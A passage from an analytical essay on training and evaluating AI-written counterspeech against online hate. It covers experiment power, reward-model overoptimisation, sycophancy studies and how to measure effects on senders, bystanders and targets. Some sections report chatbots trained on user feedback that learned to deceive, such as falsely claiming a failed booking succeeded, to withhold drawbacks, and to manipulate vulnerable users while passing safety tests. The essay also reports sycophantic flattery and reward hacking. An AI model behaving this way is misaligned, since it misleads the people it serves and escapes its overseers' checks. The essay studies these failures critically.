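For a given number of senders, it is better to test more replies on fewer people each. Even the design with 10,000 senders is nearly four times the size of the Twitter/X experiment by Bär and colleagues. If σ were one point instead of two, researchers would need about 26,000 senders, at 100 per reply, for an 80% chance of detection. Unreliable ratings would make detection harder still, because a reliability of 0.5, the rough estimate for the crowdworkers' scores, would lower the expected correlation from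 0.30 to 0.21.

Contextualised replies need a different design, because a reply that fits one post can't go to 100 people. The researchers could have a model write several replies to each post, get ratings for all of them, and pick one at random to send. They would then check whether people who got a reply rated above the average for their post were more likely to delete that post. Under the assumptions in the table, a study of about 5,800 people would have an 80% chance of detecting this relationship, but thousands of replies would each need many ratings. Rating the thousand or so contextualised replies that Bär and colleagues have already sent would be much less work, but would have only about a 20% chance of detecting it.

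The choice of replies could easily bias the answer. If the researchers included replies as poor as some of the fine-tuned ones in the Reddit study, ratings might seem to predict effects well just because annotators can spot a reply that makes no sense. Every reply should therefore be good enough that a careful organisation would be willing to post it. The replies should also come from similar accounts, since who appears to send a reply can affect the result. The experiment also needs a group that receives no reply, because ratings could rank the replies correctly even if all of them made senders behave worse. A single field experiment could test several judges if outside annotators, members of the targeted groups and a reward model all scored the same replies.

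Public health researchers have already done something similar. In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, 199 members of the public reviewed nine sets of text messages that pharmacy patients had received about COVID-19 boosters. The researchers told them what share of patients without messages had been vaccinated and asked them to predict the effect of each set. The true effects came from vaccination records. Nine sets are too few to estimate the correlation between predicted and true effects precisely, and it would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, but the method could easily be applied to counterspeech.

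Researchers could start with a cheaper randomised survey, showing each participant one randomly chosen reply and measuring the participant's attitudes afterwards, without asking for an opinion of the reply. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe compared results from 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. People often fail to act on their stated intentions, but that matters less if the survey still ranks the replies correctly by their effect on behaviour.

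This would be practical for bystanders, who are easy to recruit. But few people who post slurs would volunteer for a survey about it, and those who did might be the most ready to change.

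## What happens when a model is optimised for either score

A judge who is right only slightly more often than chance can still be useful for generate-and-select, in which a developer sends the highest-rated of several replies. The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the replies' ratings and their effects on senders. Suppose that both scores follow bell curves and that a straight line relates them (statisticians call such scores jointly normal). If we measure each score in SDs from its average, then

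expected effect of a reply with rating z = ρ × z

The highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, some distance m(n) above the mean. Choosing the highest-rated of n replies therefore raises the expected effect by

ρ × m(n)

O'Keefe's figure of 58% for campaign messages implies a ρ of about 0.25 under the earlier formula for the share of correct picks, if we ignore noise in the measured effects. For ten replies, m(n) is 1.54, so the developer gains about 0.38 SD, compared with 1.54 SD for a perfect score.

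| Replies to choose from | Gain with a perfect score (SD) | Gain if ρ = 0.25 | Gain if ρ = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.81 | −0.81 |

If ratings correlate with true effects at ρ = 0.25, choosing the top-rated of 1,000 replies gains slightly less on average than choosing the most effective of three (0.85 SD). If the replies' true effects on deletion have an SD of two percentage points, choosing the top-rated of ten adds about 0.8 points to the deletion rate, while choosing the most effective of ten adds 3.1. The top-rated of ten would be less effective than the model's average reply about 35% of the time.

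The figure of 0.25 is uncertain. The 95% interval around O'Keefe's 58% is consistent with any ρ from 0 to 0.48 and a gain from 0 to 0.74 SD. Accounting for noise could raise the estimated gain to about 0.55 SD. None of these messages were counterspeech.

The gain is also relative to the model's average reply rather than to no reply. If the average reply lowered the deletion rate by one point, perhaps because it irritates people, choosing the best of ten by rating would raise the rate by only 0.8 points. Senders would still be slightly less likely to delete their posts than if nobody had replied.

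If ρ is negative, choosing the highest-rated reply does harm, and the harm grows with the number of replies to choose from. There is no good evidence that ρ is as low as −0.25 for counterspeech. At the average rank correlation in O'Keefe's review, −0.05, choosing the highest-rated of ten replies would reduce the average effect by only about 0.08 SD. But a developer who looked only at ratings wouldn't notice the harm, because the average rating of the replies sent rises by 1.54 SD whatever ρ is.

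Selection also works only if the replies differ from one another. If a model's replies to a post vary half as much in quality as the replies used to estimate ρ, the expected gain halves. Hackenburg and colleagues found that selection increased persuasiveness less in commercial models than in open ones, possibly because, as they suggest, heavily trained models give more uniform answers.

### Why stronger optimisation can fail

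In the calculation above, extra optimisation never hurts as long as ρ is positive, but in experiments with reward models it can. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a model is optimised for an imperfect score. Human comparisons were too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

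For best-of-n selection, they found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. Choosing among n answers gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Beyond that, the optimised model is worse than the original. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

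Random noise in the ratings can't explain the fall. If a rating equals the true score plus independent bell-curve noise, then

expected true score = average + ρ² × (rating − average)

in the rating's own units. With a ρ of 0.25, each extra point of rating brings only a sixteenth of a point of true quality, but it never brings less than nothing.

Gao and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. If the longer answer in a training pair was usually better, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the language model keeps adding words long after they stop helping. Something similar could happen in counterspeech, because a correlation between judged quality and effect in ordinary replies is weak evidence about extreme ones. Annotators might reasonably prefer a reply that explains the harm in a post to one that doesn't,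 but a model trained hard on that preference could produce a list of harms so long that the person who wrote the post wouldn't finish reading it.

They also found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, so it limited the damage without giving a better result for the same amount of drift. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train on field results, because Bär and colleagues had 2,664 senders, and each supplied one noisy outcome rather than a clean comparison between two replies.

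Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. The best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Their experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(log M) fitted the peaks almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), while a straight line in M fitted much worse (0.571). The quantity √(log M) grows by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000, so extra data soon brings small returns. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to raise K in step with log M, which means that a developer with few comparisons should stop early.

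The pattern held even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Larger samples average out random errors, but they don't correct a mistaken belief that annotators share about what senders respond to. Both studies measured the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, between what labellers choose and what people want, which their experiment left out. In counterspeech, the gap between approval and effect adds to the one they measured.

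Methods that train directly on preference pairs have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same rise and fall across all the main training methods.

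Optimising one score can also leave the other almost unchanged. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers. That reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training. The true reward stayed close to zero, averaging 0.03 over the second half of training, when the surface reward averaged 1.02. This is roughly what the selection formula predicts when ρ is zero.

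### What reward models favour

Reward models share particular biases, which makes overoptimisation matter more than it would if their errors were random. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They then had people, four reward models and three commercial language models choose the better version. They used 100 questions for each feature and took the majority vote of three people as the human verdict.

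On average, the automated judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across the five features, exaggerating a feature was associated with slightly lower human preference (an average correlation of −0.12) and clearly higher reward-model preference (0.36).

Some of this seems to come from small tendencies in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models learned a much stronger preference for it than people showed in the test. When the models were also trained on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one, the average disagreement fell to 32.5%, but disagreement over answers that agreed with the user rose from 40.6%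 to 44.4%.

The preference for vagueness is a concern for counterspeech, because a reward model that favours broad statements would push a model towards replies that fit almost any hateful post. Hong and Blanco's annotators already liked one such reply. The judges in this test date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may score vague replies differently, but a developer would have to check.

People don't reward exactly what they say they value either. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated after saying which qualities mattered to them. Their top stated priorities were helpfulness and factual accuracy. Yet the ratings were at least as closely associated with length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't asked about, as with text measures of the qualities it had asked about. People may still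 have been sincere. Those who prioritised a quality did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it, so part of the mismatch lies in the text measures. But a reward model learns from text, so it may well learn to reward length and formatting.

### Flattering advice

Approval and effect move in opposite directions most clearly when people ask for advice about their own conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes in which other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

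Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery on seven-point scales, with 95% intervals.

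| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply warm or neutral in tone (804 people) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

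People rated the flattering replies higher and were less willing to apologise or make amends after reading them. This willingness fell by about 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments. People who received flattery also trusted the source more and were more inclined to return to it. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reinforce the replies that left people less willing to make amends.

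These outcomes are intentions, which may not predict behaviour. Many Reddit users expressed good intentions to Foote and colleagues' chatbots, but their comments stayed as toxic as before. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery. Writing such a letter is closer to behaviour than ticking a box, but nobody received the letters.

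The experiments also had no neutral reply, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. A developer choosing between the two replies would face the same conflict either way.

Senders on Twitter/X may have rejected replies because a machine had written them, and the second experiment offers some evidence on this. Participants who believed that a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who believed an AI had. The label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Labelling a message as AI-written can apparently lower people's opinion of it without weakening its influence, at least when they have asked for advice.

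In all three experiments, the recipients judged the replies. If the senders of hateful posts rated counterspeech, they would probably give the highest rating to a reply that agreed with them. Outside annotators have no stake in the post, so Cheng and colleagues' results don't show that annotators' ratings would favour harmful counterspeech. The risk returns when volunteers ask a chatbot to write replies for them, because the volunteers, not the senders, can give a thumbs-up. They may prefer a reply that expresses their own anger well to one that might influence the sender.

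### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

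The usual tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a randomised comparison liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. Its release process had no test for flattery, although its Model Spec already discouraged it.

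The experts' judgement conflicted with recipients' immediate approval here and was the better of the two, so the episode counts against training on such approval more than against training on judgement in general. It wasn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

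### More persuasive and less accurate

A developer could respond by training on effects, but this can make a model's claims less accurate. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model that made two open models more persuasive also lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. Training the models to imitate persuasive conversations had no clear effect on persuasion and raised that share by 4.9 points.

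The differences between two versions of GPT-4o were larger. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had not published how it trained the two versions, so nobody outside the company can say what caused the change. Telling the newer version to focus on facts and evidence made it even more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

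The likely link is the number of claims. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and models that made many claims tended to get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot using every persuasive technique would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average across their experiments was 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

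Most counterspeech replies are too short for 22 claims, so inaccuracy that comes from making many claims matters more for chatbots that argue with senders at length. But the reward model was trained only to predict changes in belief, which didn't teach it to penalise false claims. Training a reward model to predict deletions wouldn't do so either.

### Training on the recipient's reaction

Any measure of effect on senders depends on how they react, and training reinforces whatever produces the desired reaction. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users who gave a chatbot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are a form of approval, but one test shows how a model can learn to change users' behaviour to get it. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.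 Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly. After training, the chatbot left out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead.

In another test, a booking system failed without the user seeing the error. Users tended to mark the chatbot down when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. The original model, Llama 3 8B, had been safety-trained and behaved well in nearly all the tests, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of further training.

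Williams and colleagues then made only some users easy to manipulate. Only these users rewarded a chatbot therapist for encouraging their destructive habits. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else proper advice. It could tell the two groups apart because the researchers had written hints of gullibility or dependence into users' background descriptions. Such hints would usually be weaker in real posts.

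This result is relevant to counterspeech because replies seem to affect so few people. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, there was about one extra deletion for every 28 perspective messages. A model trained on deletions would therefore learn mostly from the small minority of senders whom replies can influence. If the most easily influenced of them are anxious or isolated, the model could learn to frighten those people and send everyone else something harmless. A reviewer would have trouble noticing, because if 2% of replies were manipulative, a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of containing none.

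The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was. Using a language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though in some cases the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

All of this happened with simulated users, some of whom the researchers themselves considered unrealistic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India who talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. It measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. A test of counterspeech should also measure tactics and effects separately, because a count of deletions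 doesn't show whether a sender reconsidered or panicked.

### The objection from manipulation

Someone who cares only about results might accept the panic, because the post is gone and the people it attacked are spared it. The objection is that deceiving or frightening people into better behaviour wrongs them, even if their behaviour improves. A sender who deletes a post because of a false police warning has acted on a reason that doesn't exist, and wouldn't have done so if they had known the truth. Whoever sent the warning has steered them without giving them anything to think about. People who post hate may no longer be owed a polite answer, but it is much less obvious that they are no longer owed an honest one.

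Replies that frighten the sender are harder to classify than replies that lie. "An employer may read this one day" is unwelcome but true, and the sender can weigh it like any other fact. One possible test is whether the reply would still work if the sender knew how and why it was chosen. The reminder about employers probably passes. The false police warning fails, and so does a reply that a model has tailored to signs that the sender scares easily.

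With effects the size of those measured so far, a campaign would deceive or frighten 28 people for each extra deletion, and 27 of them would behave no better than if it had left them alone. This weakens the argument that the targets of abuse matter too, and that lying to one sender may be a small wrong if it keeps a slur from thousands of readers. That argument would be serious if the lie reliably worked. It is stronger for rare posts that could lead to violence, but those are a matter for moderators or the police, and few people would leave them to an automated reply.

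The more promising answer is for developers to require honest means, set a minimum standard for every reply, and optimise effects within those limits. Some evidence suggests that this would make replies only slightly less effective. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, false claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to show much about what a determined liar could achieve. The study also measured political opinions, so we can't infer from it how a sender would react to a false threat of arrest.

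Reviewers checking for honesty also have to look for more than false statements. The chatbot that steered users towards smoking did it largely by leaving things out, so a fact-checker would have found little to correct. A reply chosen to exploit one sender's fears may contain only true sentences, and a reviewer could detect this only by comparing what the model sends to different people. A developer can also limit the information the model receives about senders. Cima and colleagues gave some of their models a sender's past comments, which could help a model trained on deletions identify people who scare easily.

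Training on approval does not avoid the objection. In Cheng and colleagues' study, replies that people liked made participants less willing to apologise, without anyone having to aim for that effect. A developer who never measures effects would not discover this.

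## Whose behaviour counts, and whether it can be measured well enough

A developer who measures the effects of replies has to decide whose behaviour to count. Field researchers have mostly followed senders, because they can watch a sender's account. But a hateful post may have a thousand readers, some of whom belong to the group it attacks. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, about 28 perspective messages produced one extra deletion. If 1,000 people had read each exchange, and the reply had changed what one in a thousand of them thought acceptable, the same 28 messages would also have changed the minds of 28 readers, whom a count of deletions would not include. Surveying readers would hardly help with an effect that small. If 10% of readers found such posts acceptable, an experiment would need about 1.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9.9%.

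### Bystanders

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, studied people who see hate online and usually say nothing. They built a mock-up of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and filled it with real hateful posts about gender, race, region and occupation. A chatbot called Civilbot answered the posts with replies that GPT-5 had written in advance. Each reply made three choices:

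- **Form:** a question or a statement.
- **Tone:** friendly, or sharp and sarcastic.
- **Appeal:** to reason, by giving facts or exposing contradictions, or to feeling, by condemning the sender or siding with the targets.

The combinations give eight strategies. The 52 participants, aged 18 to 27, opposed hate speech but rarely answered it. Each picked eight questions from a list of 27 and saw every strategy once, in random order. Before and after each reply, they rated their confidence in countering the post and their willingness to join in. Afterwards they also rated the reply itself.

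Participants gave Civilbot middling ratings of 3.33 out of 5 for credibility and 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. The table gives the p-value for each of the three choices.

| Choice | Rated quality | Acceptance of the reply | Change in confidence and willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason or feeling | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.453 |
| Question or statement | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.915 |
| Friendly or sharp | 0.104 | 0.576 | 0.198 |

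Participants rated appeals to reason clearly higher than appeals to feeling, but were no readier to speak up after the first kind than after the second. Wang and colleagues write that a friendly tone increased confidence and willingness, but their own test does not support this. Sharp, emotional statements got some of the worst ratings but did relatively well on willingness to participate, though that comparison was exploratory.

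The study could easily have missed small differences. The effect sizes imply that the analysis treated the 416 responses as if each came from a different person, which loses the main advantage of showing everyone all eight strategies. The study also had no comparison in which participants saw no reply, so even the modest overall rise in confidence and willingness might come from answering the same questions twice.

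The interviews suggest another reason why the averages barely changed. Some participants used a good reply as a model for their own, while others felt that Civilbot had done the job, so they could like its comment and move on. A weak reply discouraged some people and provoked others into correcting it. Rewarding a model for the number of bystanders who speak up would therefore be risky, because the model might learn to make mistakes that provoke people into correcting it.

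*Tackling Hate Speech Online* (Jia and Schumann, 2025) analysed answers from 246 adults in Britain who had read a Twitter thread containing a racist reply about Chinese people. For four of the five groups, the thread ended with counterspeech that either explained why the view was wrong, called on others to step in, changed the subject or insulted the sender. Participants then rated how likely they were to do eight things, such as reporting the tweet or comforting the person attacked. Only one of nine planned comparisons with the control group was significant: changing the subject raised people's intention to ignore the thread from 3.62 to 4.16 on a five-point scale (p = 0.007).

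That intention was almost as high, at 4.10, after the explanatory reply, which annotators would probably rate highest of the four. Jia and Schumann had not planned to test this. People were also less inclined to report the tweet after the explanation than after no reply (3.22 against 3.70), but this difference could be due to chance. Both results would make sense if readers felt that somebody had already dealt with the problem. With about 50 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only medium to large effects.

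Other findings are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues cite a dissertation by Niklas Cypris in which counterspeech made bystanders more willing to challenge hate and less likely to post it. Jia and Schumann cite analyses of social media in which one objection tended to be followed by more. Those analyses have far larger samples, but the objections were not randomly assigned, and a thread that attracts one objector may simply have many readers who would object anyway. Researchers can also measure actions as well as intentions. Obermaier and Schmid (2026), in *Pay it Forward?*, recorded whether people actually intervened when they saw hate speech.

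### The people under attack

Targets tend to take bystanders' silence as agreement with the hate, according to *Too civil to care?*, so even a clumsy reply might give them some comfort. Experiments with targets have found less relief than this suggests.

Obermaier, Schmuck and Saleem (2021), in *I'll be there for you?*, showed 328 Muslims in Germany an invented Facebook post about nurseries that had stopped serving pork. Some participants saw a neutral comment under it, and others saw one that called Muslims parasites. The hateful comment appeared alone or with a factual objection from "Mark", who said he wasn't a Muslim, or "Malik", who said he was.

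Compared with the neutral comment, the hateful one raised participants' sense of threat by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, and neither objection reduced it. The targets still recognised the support, rating Mark's objection 3.9 out of 5 and Malik's 4.3 for how far it defended Muslims. The lack of a reduction may be partly due to the question, which asked how degraded or threatened the hateful comment made them feel, not whether they felt less alone.

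The objections did seem to have one benefit. Participants who saw one were less inclined to write a comment insulting non-Muslim Germans, by nearly 0.6 points, than those who saw the hateful comment alone (p = 0.04 for each objector). The claim that factual correction makes victims less likely to hate back rests on this result. The result concerns only intentions, and the p-values are close enough to the significance threshold that the test should be repeated.

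Van Houtven, Acquah and Obermaier (2024), in *You Got My Back?*, ran two more experiments with members of the group under attack, one on homophobic hate speech with 225 people and one on racist hate speech with 194. Counterspeech largely failed to relieve the harm. In the racism experiment, an objection from a member of the majority did reduce the sense of threat, but only when the hate was milder. In the expert report *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, Obermaier and colleagues cite this paper and the study of German Muslims as evidence that counterspeech can reduce negative effects on targets, which is a generous reading of both.

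Targets may value support even less when it comes from a machine. One of Civilbot's readers said that its declarations of solidarity meant nothing because they came from "just a void machine". That reader was a bystander, and neither paper on targets tested support from a machine, so nobody can say yet whether targets would agree. If they do, even a perfectly written message of support from a model could do nothing for them.

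### What deletions and post counts leave out

Even for senders, each outcome measures only part of a reply's effect. Bär and colleagues checked for deletions two weeks after replying, so a post deleted after ten minutes counts the same as one deleted after thirteen days, by which time nearly everyone who would see it already had. The sender's motive is also unknown. Someone may delete a post out of shame, to stop the notifications, or to post the same thought again in words less likely to draw a reply.

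Silence is just as ambiguous, because a sender who stops posting hate on Twitter/X may have reconsidered, opened a second account or moved to a Telegram channel where nobody objects. The field experiments followed one account on one platform, so a reply that drives people elsewhere looks like a success. Senders who make their accounts private drop out of the data. In the Twitter/X experiment, private and suspended accounts made up 3.6% of the sample, slightly more than the largest gap in deletion rates between any reply group and the control group. Bär and colleagues found no significant difference in these losses between the groups, but a reply that led a few people to carry on in private would be hard to detect.

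Counts of hateful posts depend on which posts the researchers collect. Bär and colleagues collected at most the 100 most recent posts from each sender's two-week period. A sender who writes 50 posts a day, one in ten of them hateful, writes 70 hateful posts in a fortnight, but the last 100 posts cover only the final two days and contain about ten hateful ones. If a reply halves this person's posting, hateful and otherwise, the true number falls to 35, but the researchers still count about ten. The cap hides the most about the people who post the most hate and hardly matters for people who post occasionally.

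The counts also depend on a classifier. Suppose it catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If ten of a sender's 100 posts are hateful, it flags 12.5 on average (8 correctly and 4.5 wrongly). If a reply cuts the hateful posts to eight in 100, it flags 11 (6.4 correctly and 4.6 wrongly), so a 20% fall in hateful posts is measured as a 12% fall.

Now suppose the reply changes only the sender's vocabulary. The sender swaps slurs for coded words, and the classifier catches 50% of the hateful posts instead of 80%. It now reports 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, an apparent fall of 24%, although the amount of hate hasn't changed. This is a realistic worry. Obermaier and colleagues note in their expert report that implicit hate is more common than explicit hate, and that both people and software struggle to detect it.

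Average toxicity can mislead in other ways. A courteous argument for expelling a minority may score lower than swearing at a referee. The average also falls if a sender posts as much hate as before but adds more harmless posts. Measures of toxicity and of hateful posts can also give different results for the same reply, as they did for the model's appeals to empathy in the Twitter/X experiment.

The length of the follow-up can change the answer too. Jia and Schumann cite work on German Twitter in which simple opinions and sarcasm were followed by more hate at first but less in the long run. A short trial might record only the increase.

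Random assignment protects against some measurement errors, because errors that affect every group alike mostly make a real difference harder to detect and rarely create a false one. Errors caused by the reply itself are more worrying, such as when it leads people to switch to coded language or another platform. Training a model on the outcome would reward it for causing these errors.

### How many senders an experiment needs

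Suppose the outcome is deletion and the researchers measure it perfectly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the true deletion rates without and with the reply. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

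Bär and colleagues measured deletion rates of 7.13% with no reply and 7.72% after a generic warning. If those were the true rates, the formula's numerator would be about 1.08 and its denominator 0.0059², or 0.000035, which gives about 31,000 senders per group.

With about 533 in each group, the smallest difference the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting was about 4.4 percentage points, assuming outcomes varied as much in the other group as in the control group. Since variation changes with the rate, the smallest detectable difference is nearer 5 points for a rise and 3.8 for a fall. A reply would have had to increase deletions by well over half for the experiment to detect the effect reliably.

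Bär and colleagues recruited 2,778 senders over 36 weekdays, or about 77 a day. The last column of the table shows how long a simple comparison of one reply with silence would take at that pace.

| True deletion rate with the reply | Rise in percentage points | Senders per group | Weekdays of recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.13% | 5 | 540 | 14 |
| 10.13% | 3 | 1,370 | 36 |
| 9.13% | 2 | 2,900 | 76 |
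| 8.13% | 1 | 11,100 | 290 |
| 7.72% | 0.59 | 31,000 | 800 |

That experiment would take 800 weekdays, a little over three years, and by the end the platform and the model that wrote the replies would probably have changed. It would also produce only one result, about one kind of reply. An annotator who compared one pair of replies a minute would get through 62,000 pairs, one for each sender in the experiment, in about six months of full-time work, and each comparison could be used to train a reward model.

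Counts of later hateful posts are more sensitive, partly because researchers can adjust for how much hate each sender posted before. The estimate of 1.03 fewer posts after a generic warning had a p-value of 0.022, which implies a standard error of about 0.45. The smallest reduction the experiment could reliably detect was therefore about 1.3 posts, or 14% of the control group's average. Researchers would need about 3,400 senders per group to detect a reduction of 5.5%, the estimate for people who received the celebrity videos in Nigeria. A study of that size is feasible for a platform, though not for most universities.

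A developer doesn't need to know each reply's effect before training on it, because reward models learn from many noisy examples. The developer could pair similar senders, give each a different reply, and mark as "preferred" whichever reply led to a deletion. But with true deletion rates of 7.13% and 7.72%, 86% of pairs would give no preference, usually because neither sender deleted anything. In the remaining pairs, the better reply would be marked as preferred only 52% of the time. Even with rates of 7% and 10%, that figure would be only 60%. Annotators give a preference for nearly every pair, though they may be answering the wrong question.

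### Getting more from each sender

The simplest remedy is to pool replies of the same kind. In Bär and colleagues' study, comparing the two groups that received the model's replies with the two that received stock messages lowers the smallest detectable difference in deletions from 4.4 points to about 3.1. They ran this and similar pooled analyses as checks and report consistent findings. But an average for all warnings would hide any difference between generic and contextualised ones. Pooling helps a developer choose a strategy, but not choose between two replies that use the same one.

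In an adaptive experiment, researchers begin by sending every candidate reply equally often, then send the promising ones to more of the later senders. Fewer people receive bad replies, and the worst candidates drop out early. But early results are mostly luck when so few people delete. After 100 senders each, a reply with a true deletion rate of 7% would have at least as many deletions as one with a rate of 10% about a quarter of the time. If the outcome takes two weeks to observe, the experiment also adapts slowly. The final averages need correcting too, because researchers stop sending a reply that starts unluckily before later results can offset the bad start.

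A third approach combines a few measured outcomes with many predictions. The developer generates a large number of replies, has a classifier predict the outcome of each, and sends a random sample of them to real senders. Then

estimated average outcome = average prediction for the unsent replies + average of (actual − predicted) for the sent replies

Suppose the classifier predicts that 11% of the unsent replies would lead to deletion. For the replies in the sample, it predicted 10%, but only 7% of the senders deleted. The corrected estimate is 11 + (7 − 10) = 8%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Unlike a surrogate, the classifier can be wrong on average without biasing the estimate, because we use the sample to measure and correct the error.

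The gain in precision depends on how well the classifier predicts individual outcomes. If its predictions correlate at 0.3 with what senders do, the estimate is at best as precise as one from an experiment with 10% more senders. At 0.6, that rises to 56% more. The outcome classifiers built so far for counterspeech are weak, so the gain would probably be near the lower figure. The method also corrects only the average, whereas training a model requires knowing which of two replies to the same post is better.

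With all three remedies, it is easier to compare strategies or whole models than single replies. This suggests using field experiments to check a model after training, much as drug companies run trials on a few finished candidates rather than on every molecule they consider.

### Consent

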